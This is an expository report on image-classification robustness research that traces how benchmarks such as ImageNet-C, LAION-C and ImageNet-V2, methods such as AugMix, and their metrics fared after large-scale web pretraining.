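# What Lasted from Robustness Research: Benchmarks and Training Methods after Large-Scale Pretraining

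## The claim and the background needed to judge it

Robustness research in machine learning studies why models lose accuracy on data unlike their training data, and how to train models that lose less. Between about 2017 and 2021, researchers in this area, many of them working on image classification, built test sets on which standard classifiers failed and devised changes to training that aimed to repair the failures. From 2021 on, models trained on hundreds of millions of web images outperformed models trained with many of those methods. One reading of this history is that the field's lasting contribution was its test sets and the habits of measurement that grew up around them.

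### Distribution shift

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) includes a test of software that looks for breast cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes, using tissue slides from five hospitals. The model predicts whether a small square of a slide, 96 pixels on a side, contains tumour. Half of the squares do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A standard network scored 93.2% on new squares from the hospitals it had trained on and 70.3% on squares from a hospital not included in its training data, losing more than half of its advantage over guessing. Hospitals seem to differ mainly in how they stain the tissue, which changes the colours in the image but not the diagnosis.

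A distribution shift is a difference of this kind between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. Data from the same source as the training set are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) defines a shift formally as P₁(x, y) ≠ P₂(x, y), where x is the inputs, y is the labels, and the subscripts mark the two datasets. In covariate shift, only the inputs change, as when the new hospital uses a different stain but the same tissue still counts as tumour. In prior probability shift, the mix of labels changes, as when the hospital treats more advanced cancers. In concept drift, the relation between image and label changes, as when its pathologists draw the line between tumour and healthy tissue somewhere else. Most real shifts combine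 these. Groh objects that these terms describe a symptom, the difference between two samples, and leave out the process that produced them.

Koh and colleagues sort shifts differently, by what the model saw in training. In domain generalization, the test data come from places that are not in the training set, as with the fifth hospital. In subpopulation shift, every group appears in training, but some groups are rare. The usual measure for subpopulation shift is worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

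The two hospital scores come from different slides, so some of the 23-point gap could arise because the new hospital's slides are harder for any model. To control for this, where they have enough data, Koh and colleagues prefer to train a second model partly on the new source and test both models on the same images.

### Ordinary training, robustness methods and benchmarks

The standard network in the hospital example was trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given n labelled examples, ERM looks for the model f with the lowest average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how wrong each prediction is. This average doesn't distinguish patterns that will hold elsewhere from those that just happen to hold in the training set. Groh repeats the standard example, in which most training photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand. A model can then easily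 lower its loss by relying on the background, which leads it to classify a cow on a beach as a camel.

A robustness method is a change to training, data augmentation or architecture intended to reduce the loss of accuracy under shift. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) sorts domain generalization methods into families. Some train a network to compute similar internal features for every source of data. Others look for one classifier that works across all the sources, minimize the loss on the worst group instead of the average, or rehearse adaptation to new domains during training. Another family, data augmentation, alters the training images to make them more varied. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Safety*, Hendrycks (2022) describes AugMix, a data augmentation technique he helped develop that randomly mixes augmented images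 together. ERM is the natural baseline for all of these methods, because a method that cannot beat ordinary training does not justify its extra complexity.

A benchmark is a fixed test set with a metric and rules for its use. Groh says benchmarks serve both as a common standard for comparing methods and as an imperfect model of the real world. A benchmark can serve the first purpose without the second, since it may still rank models clearly long after its images have stopped resembling any that would cause errors in real use.

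Researchers also inherit measurement habits along with test sets, and these habits can outlast all the datasets they were first used on. *Measuring and Forecasting Risks from AI* makes the broader distinction in a section headed "Measurement Isn't Just Benchmarks". Such habits include reporting accuracy under shift alongside ordinary accuracy, reporting worst-group accuracy alongside the average, and tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method.

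### What large-scale pretraining changed

Until about 2021, most robustness work on images started from ImageNet, a collection with 1.28 million training photographs sorted by hand into 1,000 classes. In large-scale pretraining, a developer instead starts by training one general model on a very large amount of data, mostly from the web, and then applies it to particular tasks.

Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI brought this to image classification with CLIP, described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million images with their accompanying texts from the internet and trained two networks together, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. Each training step took 32,768 image-text pairs and adjusted both networks to make the lists more similar for the true pairs and less similar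 for the billion or so false pairings. Nobody had to assign the images to classes. To classify a photograph, a user inserts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." and picks the sentence whose list is closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot use because the model does the task without training on labelled examples of it. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all 1.28 million labelled photographs, and it kept more of its accuracy under natural shifts than ImageNet models did. It was weak at counting objects, classifying satellite images, and finding tumours in lymph nodes, the task in the hospital example. Radford and colleagues doubted that a zero-shot test of tumour detection means much, since almost any human without instruction would fail it too.

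CLIP and its successors made the definitions above harder to apply. When everyone trained on ImageNet, researchers could create out-of-distribution test images by blurring ImageNet pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that web collections already contain blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures, so most of the distortions in ImageNet-C, the best-known test of this kind, are no longer out-of-distribution for a model trained on web data. They argue that CLIP's better scores on the older tests may come from a smaller gap between training and test data rather than from a greater ability to generalize.

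Robustness methods also used to shape the whole of training on the labelled data, but now they can shape at most fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a task. According to *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, domain generalization was highly effective in the era of ImageNet pretraining, but robust fine-tuning methods suit the newer models better.

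### The claim in two halves

The claim is that large-scale pretraining made the robustness methods of 2017 to 2021 obsolete, but not the test sets and measurement habits of those years. Each half needs its own evidence, because either could be true without the other.

In this report, a method is obsolete if a pretrained model without it does at least as well on the same test. This standard is narrow, because adding the method might still improve the pretrained model, and there is early evidence that it sometimes does. In a thesis chapter written with Kimin Lee and Mantas Mazeika, Hendrycks reports experiments from before CLIP in which pretraining alone beat some techniques designed for a specific robustness problem. Pretraining also combined well with task-specific methods. Its largest reported gain, about 10 percentage points over the previous best result on adversarial examples (inputs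 that an attacker has altered to cause errors), came from adding pretraining to adversarial training, a robustness method.

The standard also makes the two halves of the claim more dependent on each other than they appear. The evidence that a method is obsolete comes from scores on a test set. If the pretrained model has already seen images like those in the test, its higher score is weaker evidence against the method. So someone who believes Li and colleagues about ImageNet-C should become less sure of both halves of the claim.

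The first half of the claim doesn't hold in every case either, on the evidence so far. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that foundation models, the usual name for large pretrained models, do well on datasets with controlled shifts but often help little on real-world ones. In the same experiments, some methods, especially augmentation, beat large models when they started from ImageNet-pretrained weights and the data had no misleading correlation like the one between cows and grass. They did not have this advantage when the networks were trained from scratch.

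Judging the claim also requires separating methods that worked until something better came along from methods that never worked on natural data. AugMix is in the first group, at least on artificial corruptions, where Hendrycks rates it the best of its kind at the time. The hospital test gives an example of the second. Ordinary training (ERM) scored 70.3% on the unseen hospital, while three methods that use the hospital labels, also tested by Koh and colleagues, scored 68.4%, 64.2% and 59.5%. Scores varied by six to eight points between repeated runs, so the order of the four is unreliable, but there is no sign that the three methods improved on ERM. Drawing on an earlier comparison of ImageNet models, Radford and colleagues report more generally that several techniques improved accuracy under synthetic shifts but often failed to bring consistent gains under natural ones. Counting such methods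 as ones that pretraining made obsolete would overstate the claim, since ordinary training had already matched them.

Four survival grades record what became of each output, and each case below ends with them:

- In use for its original purpose: researchers still apply it, to current models, for the job its makers had in mind.
- Reused for another purpose: people still apply it, but to a different problem or in a different role.
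- Ancestor of a current practice: few people use the thing itself, but a practice in use today descends from it.
- History only: it appears in surveys and related-work sections and has no current users or clear descendants.

The grades describe use and don't directly measure merit. A widely used benchmark can be saturated, meaning that the leading models score too close to the ceiling, or to one another, to be distinguished. A test set and a method from the same paper may get different grades.

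### Why metrics might outlast methods

The claim has no canonical statement, but a few authors come close. The closest is *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, which Thomas Woodside posted as the second part of a series called Pragmatic AI Safety. It describes machine learning as a field of periodic "tsunamis" that wipe out earlier techniques, such as the language-processing methods that preceded BERT (an early pretrained language model) and most of the computer vision that preceded AlexNet (the network that began the deep-learning period in vision). It argues that someone who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented an algorithm that would still be useful today, but could have built a dataset that would be, or trained people who would go on working. On this view, datasets, research communities and a culture of safety outlast the techniques. The post generalizes from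 earlier upheavals and does not count the robustness datasets that lasted through the latest one.

The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* (2022), written by its director, Dan Hendrycks, with help from Woodside, explains the reasoning behind it at more length. Its premise is that metrics drive the field. A metric turns a vague worry into a number, which lets people detect small improvements that add up across many groups. Anyone who wants the field to work on a problem should therefore define a metric for it. The document recommends that a benchmark have at least a few thousand test examples, so that a gain of 1% is visible. The benchmark should also report one overall figure, start from low scores, and not need frequent updates. Hendrycks treats the factors in a benchmark's success as multiplicative, so one that is hard to run or easy to game may have no influence, however good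 the rest of its design.

His thesis applies this to ImageNet-C, which he made with Thomas Dietterich by corrupting ImageNet's evaluation images, and gives reasons why the design helped. Because everyone used the same corruptions, nobody could pick the ones that suited a favoured method or change the target midway. Using many corruptions made the test harder to game and helped to screen out weaker methods. Because the images came from ImageNet, many existing models could be tested immediately. The results were also likely to carry over to other vision tasks, since ImageNet accuracy correlates strongly with performance on them. He puts his own work in the same order, with benchmarks first and better methods afterwards.

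ImageNet-C was a meaningful test because models were trained on ImageNet and then tested on corruptions they had not seen. This requires knowing what is in the training set, which people no longer do with web-scale pretraining. The Center for AI Safety post acknowledges part of this difficulty, saying that benchmarks may eventually be solved while the underlying problem remains, and that new benchmarks then become necessary. But if each test set is eventually replaced, the lasting contribution is closer to the practice of testing than to any particular test.

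Hendrycks has a stake in both benchmarks and training methods, since he built the benchmark ImageNet-C and the training method AugMix. A more serious problem is that, as he observes in the post, the most used benchmarks are the most likely to be used again. If so, a test set can last because everyone else reports results on it, and its survival is weak evidence that it measures something worth knowing.

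Others doubt that metrics direct research well. A commenter on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers Go Up Science* wants junior researchers to aim at understanding misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), "not to optimize on proxies that someone else has designed". The commenter accepts that metrics direct research but expects any such proxy to be a bad one. In *Safetywashing* (2024), a later paper from the Center for AI Safety, Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, call AI safety "poorly defined and inconsistently measured" and question whether its benchmarks measure safety progress.

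Two rival views reject the claim more directly. One is that a method no longer needed for its original purpose may become useful for another in a later kind of system, so it can be too early to call it obsolete. The other is that neither the methods nor the test sets mattered much, because the gains came from more data and larger models that developers would have built anyway.

*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence for the second rival. The researchers split the images in five datasets from DomainBed, an established collection of domain generalization tests, by how closely a CLIP-type model matched each image to its correct label before any fine-tuning. Every method they tested did poorly on the badly matched images, and the recent methods did no better there than a combination of older ones. The recent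 methods excelled on the well-matched images, which suggests that much of the apparent progress in methods was progress in pretraining. This result counts against the methods more than against the test sets, though, because the researchers found it by dividing an old benchmark in a new way.

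## ImageNet-C: blur, noise and weather added to images

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 types of corruption, each at five strengths, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, has 75 corrupted copies of every image, or 3.75 million in total. Three of the corruptions add noise. Gaussian noise resembles the grain of a photograph taken in low light, shot noise resembles the unevenness caused by light arriving in discrete packets, and impulse noise resembles the coloured specks caused by bit errors. Four corruptions imitate the blur from a badly focused lens, frosted glass, a moving camera or a camera moving quickly towards its subject. Another four imitate weather and daylight (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness). The remaining four are changed contrast, local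 stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. A program generates the corruptions with some randomness where possible, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

Much robustness research at the time concerned adversarial examples, which test a model's worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure the average case, using corruptions such as fog that are not chosen to fool the model. They defined corruption robustness as E_c[P(f(c(x)) = y)], the probability that a model f still gives the correct label y after a corruption c is applied to an image x, averaged over the corruptions.

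### The score

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet gets 88.6% of images wrong under Gaussian noise and 56.5% wrong under changed brightness, averaged over the five strengths. To put the corruptions on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each model's errors by AlexNet's. If E(s, c) is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) is AlexNet's, the Corruption Error is

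CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ A(s, c)

and the mean Corruption Error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

For ResNet-50, the paper reports Corruption Errors of 80, 82 and 83 on the noise corruptions; 75, 89, 78 and 80 on blur; 78, 75, 66 and 57 on weather; and 71, 85, 77 and 77 on the digital group. These average 76.9, slightly above the stated mCE of 76.7 because the printed values are rounded to whole numbers. Each value is relative to AlexNet's error on the same corruption, so the mCE is not an error rate. Multiplying each value by AlexNet's error gives ResNet-50 an average error of about 61% on the corrupted images, against 23.9% on clean ones.

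A model can lower its mCE just by being more accurate everywhere. The relative mCE therefore looks only at how much worse a model gets:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [A(s, c) − A(clean)]

Gaussian noise increases ResNet-50's error by 47.0 points, from 23.9% to about 70.9%, and AlexNet's by 45.1 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%. The ratio of these increases is 1.04, which the paper reports as 104. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100, and the VGG networks that came between them score between 111 and 123. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that better accuracy explained most of the fall in mCE.

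In the same experiments, however, networks that combine features from more of their layers or branches did improve on relative mCE. ResNeXt-50 scored 88.6 and the larger ResNeXt-101 scored 80.1. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6%) but still had a lower relative mCE, at 92.8. The conclusion above also depends on counting losses in percentage points. AlexNet gets only 56.5% of clean images right, so it has less accuracy to lose, and on the harder corruptions it is not far from guessing. By the same back-calculation as above, AlexNet keeps about 37% of its clean accuracy on the damaged images and ResNet-50 keeps about 51%, so robustness had improved in proportional terms. Effective robustness, which the next section covers, is a later attempt to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy.

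### The rule about training data

The protocol lets researchers train on ImageNet and any other training sets they choose, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions and expect anyone who does to disclose it. In earlier experiments, networks trained on one kind of blur did not cope with other kinds, so a good score after training on the 15 corruptions would overstate a model's robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four other corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (drops of mud or rain on the lens) and changed colour saturation.

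The rule relied on researchers' honesty, which was workable while they mostly trained on ImageNet. Training on hundreds of millions of web images defeats the rule's purpose without breaking its wording, which allows other training sets. Enforcing that purpose would mean finding and deleting every noisy, blurred, pixelated or badly compressed picture in the collection, and deleting snow and fog as well would remove ordinary photographs of winter. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, for the names of the corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures resembling those in all four groups. Outsiders cannot run this search on a developer's private collection.

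### The methods and their gains

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested several ways to make classifiers more robust. Evening out local contrast before classification lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 74.5. Removing noise before classification raised it to 82.1, apparently because the filter also removed fine detail from images without noise. This harm would not have shown up on a benchmark made up only of noisy images.

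The largest gain from a training method reported in the ImageNet-C paper came from Stylized ImageNet, which Geirhos and colleagues published in the same year. A style-transfer network repaints each training photograph in the style of an artwork, changing its textures but leaving the shapes mostly intact, so that a classifier has to rely less on texture. ResNet-50 trained on both the ordinary and the repainted images had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 69.3. The benchmark gave the method a score that others could try to beat, although it did not prompt the method's development.

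Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, aimed at ImageNet-C directly. AugMix takes a training image and runs it through three separate chains of simple operations, such as rotating it, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels. Each chain has one to three operations, picked at random and applied at random strength. A long chain soon makes an image unrecognizable, so AugMix blends the three results with random weights into one image, x_aug, and then blends that with the original:

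x_augmix = m · x_orig + (1 − m) · x_aug

where m is a random number between 0 and 1. For every image, the network processes the original and two different AugMix versions. The training loss is the usual classification loss on the original plus a penalty that grows as the three predictions diverge:

L(p_orig, y) + λ · JS(p_orig; p_augmix1; p_augmix2)

JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is the average distance of the three predictions from their mean.

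The gains were large on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. Averaged over four networks, error fell from 29.0% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 55.6% to 38.3% on the hundred-class version. Error fell for every corruption at every strength.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which uses a neural network to vary the training images. It passes each one through a network that outputs images, such as one built to sharpen low-resolution pictures, while zeroing some of the network's weights or flipping the sign of some of its activations. The output still shows the same object, distorted in ways nobody designed by hand. DeepAugment lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 60.4, and adding AugMix lowered it to 53.6. In 2020 this combination could still outperform a network pretrained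 on about a billion Instagram images, roughly a thousand times more labelled data.

### Did the methods only imitate the test?

To follow the training rule, AugMix removes contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out part of an image) from the standard list of operations and uses no noise or blur, so that no training operation overlaps with a test corruption. When it compares itself with a rival method that adds patches of Gaussian noise, it switches the rival to uniform noise, because Gaussian noise is in ImageNet-C. The two kinds of noise have different names, but they look much alike to a person and may look much alike to a network.

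In 2021, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie found that augmentations helped on ImageNet-C mainly when they resembled its corruptions. Li and colleagues go further, saying the augmentations worked well only because of this resemblance. By either account, part of the fall in mCE came from making the training images more like the test images. But resemblance isn't enough by itself. When Hendrycks and Dietterich used stability training to fine-tune ResNet-50 on images with uniform noise, its mCE got worse at every setting.

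Evidence also suggests that the gains extended beyond ImageNet-C. Hendrycks, Dorundo and their co-authors collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr and found that results on ImageNet-C's artificial blur correlated with results on real blur. AugMix and DeepAugment also lowered errors on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. But when networks trained on photographs of North American shop fronts were tested on French ones, error rates roughly doubled and no augmentation helped much. The methods seem to have made networks less sensitive to texture and fine detail but to have helped little with other changes.

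Mintun's finding also adds to the doubt about whether pretraining made these methods obsolete. A web collection improves the mCE in the same way as an augmentation that resembles the test, by adding images similar to the test images to the training data, but it does so on a far larger scale.

### LAION-C and the meaning of a high score

Li and colleagues built LAION-C to find out how web-trained models cope with damage that is rare on the web. They kept most of the ImageNet-C design, including its five strengths and its use of ImageNet validation images, and replaced the corruptions with six artificial ones:

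- Mosaic rebuilds the image from tiles, each of which is another picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short, slightly bent vertical strokes.
- Luminance Checkerboard lightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric Shapes covers the image with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers scatters small patches of other photographs over it.

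The test set groups ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, because people cannot pick from a thousand labels. It has 131,040 images, made from 273 images per class.

Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections as a neural network represents them, to show that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C. With a CLIP model as the network, the distance from LAION images was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also cite models' lower scores on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because a test can be hard for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Neither result shows that the distortions are absent from web data. Photo mosaics and glitch effects are popular on the internet, and the code for LAION-C's Glitched distortion follows a public tool for making such effects.

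The study tested 58 models and ran a laboratory experiment with 19 university students. Each student saw 600 images, for 11,400 trials. Each image stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. Students earned a small bonus for high accuracy. Each student worked on two of the distortions, so about six people judged each distortion.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the distortions simply destroy the image. They fine-tuned a large vision transformer, pretrained on two billion LAION images, on about 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions applied. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. "Best model" is the highest score among the 18 models they list individually.

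| Distortion | Best human | Best model | Transformer before fine-tuning | Transformer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

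The distorted images clearly keep enough information for a classifier. The last two columns also show the kind of gain the ImageNet-C rule was meant to prevent. Training on the test distortions raised the transformer's average accuracy from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean images barely changed.

The best human scores averaged 55.2% over the six distortions, and the average human scored 47.0%. The best single model, a very large transformer called EVA, scored 67.5%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, so these general-purpose models from 2024 were about level with the best people. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 19.9%. The best people were slightly ahead of the models on Mosaic and Glitched, and they beat every model on Vertical Lines at its greatest strength.

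Web-trained models may score well on ImageNet-C because they are robust or because their training data contained similar distortions, and results on LAION-C suggest that both contribute. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the best models outperformed people on LAION-C's new distortions. But near-ceiling scores on ImageNet-C had hidden large differences between models. Two transformers pretrained on LAION images score 88.6% and 85.4% on clean ImageNet, but 57.3% and 36.4% on LAION-C. Across nine models pretrained on LAION, the standard deviation of scores was about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on other out-of-distribution test sets. A high ImageNet-C score therefore doesn't show that a particular web-trained model is robust, although some high-scoring models are.

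ImageNet-C rankings still partly match those on the newer benchmark. Li and colleagues found a Kendall's τ of 0.66 between the two rankings of 40 models that reach at least 60% on ImageNet-C. Ignoring ties, the two benchmarks order a random pair of these models the same way about 83% of the time.

Beating people on LAION-C is also limited evidence that a model recognizes objects better than people do. At full strength, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models name it from what remains of the background. Such a model could lose its advantage if the background didn't match the object. Models and people also tend to fail on different images.

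### What researchers use ImageNet-C for in 2025 and 2026

The newest uses take advantage of something other than its difficulty, namely that every damaged image has a clean original. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, use the pairs to test steering, which means editing a model's internal representation of an input while it runs, with no further training. They treat a corruption as a concept, find a direction v in the representation that stands for it, and remove that direction from the representation h of a damaged image:

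h̄ = h − (vᵀh)v

If steering works, the model should then classify the damaged image as accurately as the clean original. Their measure, steering disparity, is the share of the lost accuracy that steering fails to recover, so 0 means full recovery and 1 means none. Few datasets allow this measurement, because natural photographs rarely come with a copy that differs in only one property.

For SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, almost every method could detect shot noise and glass blur with near-perfect accuracy, but none came close to undoing their effect. The best disparity was 0.93 on shot noise and 0.81 on glass blur. Zaigrajew and colleagues credit a method based on principal component analysis with optimal disparity on ImageNet-C, but it scored 0.93 and 0.91 on these two corruptions, so it recovered less than a tenth of the lost accuracy. Another method, which had almost completely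 removed the effect of a watermark that made the model confuse huskies and cats, made the corrupted images harder to classify.

Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, study whether one model can pass a desirable behaviour on to another. They are motivated by alignment and give fairness and honesty as examples of such behaviours, but the one they test is robustness. They train a small teacher network on images with all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, then train a student on clean images from a different dataset. An extra loss term pushes the similarities among the student's representations of a batch of images to match the teacher's. When they transferred robustness from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the students' accuracy over clean and corrupted images rose by about 4.5 points, which closed 32.6% of the gap to a student trained directly on corruptions. The next best method closed 16.2%. *BIRD*'s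 method also worked, though less well, when the student was 25 times larger than the teacher.

This reverses the 2019 rule. The teachers train on the 15 test corruptions, and the test uses the four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning. These four are similar to the 15 (speckle noise resembles shot noise, and Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur), so Mintun's objection applies here too. The experiment is therefore better evidence about transferring robustness from the teachers than about robustness to truly new corruptions. But because the datasets are small, Pogoncheff and Beyeler know what every network was trained on.

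Researchers now mostly use newer images for ImageNet-C's original purpose, testing how well classifiers handle damaged images. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) argue that simple corruptions often fail to capture real-world changes. They use an image generator to make pictures in which snow, fog or a painting style increases step by step. They test more than 40 classifiers on about 192,000 of these images, covering 14 kinds of change. Their summary score is still the relative corruption error, divided by AlexNet's. Their results suggest that this score is limited, because the ranking of models sometimes changes as the shift gets stronger and an average can't show that. They therefore recommend reporting accuracy at each strength.

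### Survival grades

- Data: reused for another purpose. As a test of whether web-trained models can handle unfamiliar damage, ImageNet-C no longer works well, but as a supply of matched clean and damaged images it has new users. It can still serve its original purpose for models trained only on known data.
- Metric: in use for its original purpose. CNS-Bench reports the relative score on new images, although LAION-C uses plain accuracy, and a network from 2012 is an odd yardstick for current models.
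- Rule: ancestor of a current practice. Nobody can enforce it for ImageNet-C on web-trained models, so Li and colleagues chose distortions that they expected to be rare in web data. They then repeated the old rule for their own set, asking researchers not to train on it except for analysis.
- Methods: history only, with some doubt about AugMix. Li and colleagues' descriptions of the 18 models mention none of the three methods. Some of those models did train with random augmentation, but through RandAugment, a separate method that draws on the same stock of operations as AugMix. The doubt comes from the 2025 study of concurrent shifts described in the previous section, in which augmentation could still beat large models when training started from ImageNet weights.

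## ImageNet-V2 and the measure of effective robustness

ImageNet-V2 consists of 10,000 new photographs, unlike ImageNet-C, which uses existing photographs corrupted by software. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected the new photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Researchers had been tuning classifiers on the same ImageNet validation images for almost ten years, so the scores might have come to reflect those particular images as much as a general ability to recognize objects. Testing on new images from the same source would show how much of the progress was real.

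### Rebuilding the test set

ImageNet's makers had searched Flickr for photos of each class and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick out the correct ones. Recht and colleagues repeated both steps, using only photos uploaded in a similar period to ImageNet's. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidates for one class, with a definition and a link to a Wikipedia page, and selected every image that showed the object, even if clutter partly hid it. At least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of these workers who selected it.

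Every grid also included at least six images from the original validation set, so the researchers could measure how often the same workers selected them. For each class, they estimated the distribution of selection frequencies among the original images, drew ten new images to match it, and removed any mislabelled ones by hand. The average selection frequency was 0.73 for the new set and 0.71 for the original.

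All the models did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. PNASNet, the most accurate model on the original images, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking barely changed. PNASNet slipped from first place to third, the similar NASNet rose from fourth to first with almost the same score, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place. A straight line describes the results well:

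new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

The slope is slightly above 1, so a gain of one point on the old images came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new ones.

This result counts against overfitting to the old test set as the explanation for the drop. Later models lost the least accuracy on the new images, but overfitting should have made them lose the most, since they came out of more rounds of tuning on the old ones. Chance doesn't explain the drop either, since the sampling error with 10,000 images is about one percentage point in either direction. Recht and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

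They attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images. To check this, they drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. One used images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 (0.85 on average), and the models scored only 3.2 points lower than on the original images. The other used the ten most frequently selected images in each class (0.93 on average), and the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original. The sampling rule alone therefore changed average accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks after AlexNet.

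That sensitivity also makes the size of the drop uncertain. Between the sets averaging 0.85 and 0.73, accuracy fell by 8.6 points, or about 0.7 points per 0.01 of selection frequency. Each image's frequency is a rough estimate from about ten votes. If the true selection frequency of the new images were 0.05 lower than that of the old ones, the mismatch alone could explain more than three points of the 11.8-point average drop, though it would not change the finding about the ranking.

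### Why the ranking stayed the same

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a test can get harder for everyone without reordering anyone. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on the whole set is

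accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A classifier with more skill then scores higher on every test set, however hard the set is. Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to the accuracies, which statisticians call putting them on the probit scale, turns the relation between two test sets into a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

Here u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1), with 1 marking the old set and 2 the new one. Harder new images make v negative, which lowers the whole line. Recht and colleagues present this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation, but the probit scale did fit their results better than raw percentages. The model also assumes that the same images are hard for all classifiers, which might not be true of a classifier trained on very different data.

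### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely this regularity holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy under a distribution shift. A straight line on the probit scale explained 99.6% of the variance for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2. Such a line explained 98.4% for models tested on satellite photographs from later years and scored on the worst-performing region.

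Older methods such as kernel machines fell on the same line as deep networks. Larger models, longer training and more training data from the same source moved a model up the line but not off it. On these shifts, researchers could improve accuracy on unfamiliar data by improving accuracy on familiar data, but they had no obvious way to improve it beyond that.

One exception to this regularity is the hospital test from WILDS. Models that scored 95% on tissue from the hospitals they had trained on scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on tissue from the new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 images was another exception, with an R² of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

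Accuracy on shifted data can even fall as ordinary accuracy rises. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to cause this. Researchers therefore need to check whether the usual linear relation holds for each pair of datasets, because effective robustness is measured against that line and has no clear meaning where it fails.

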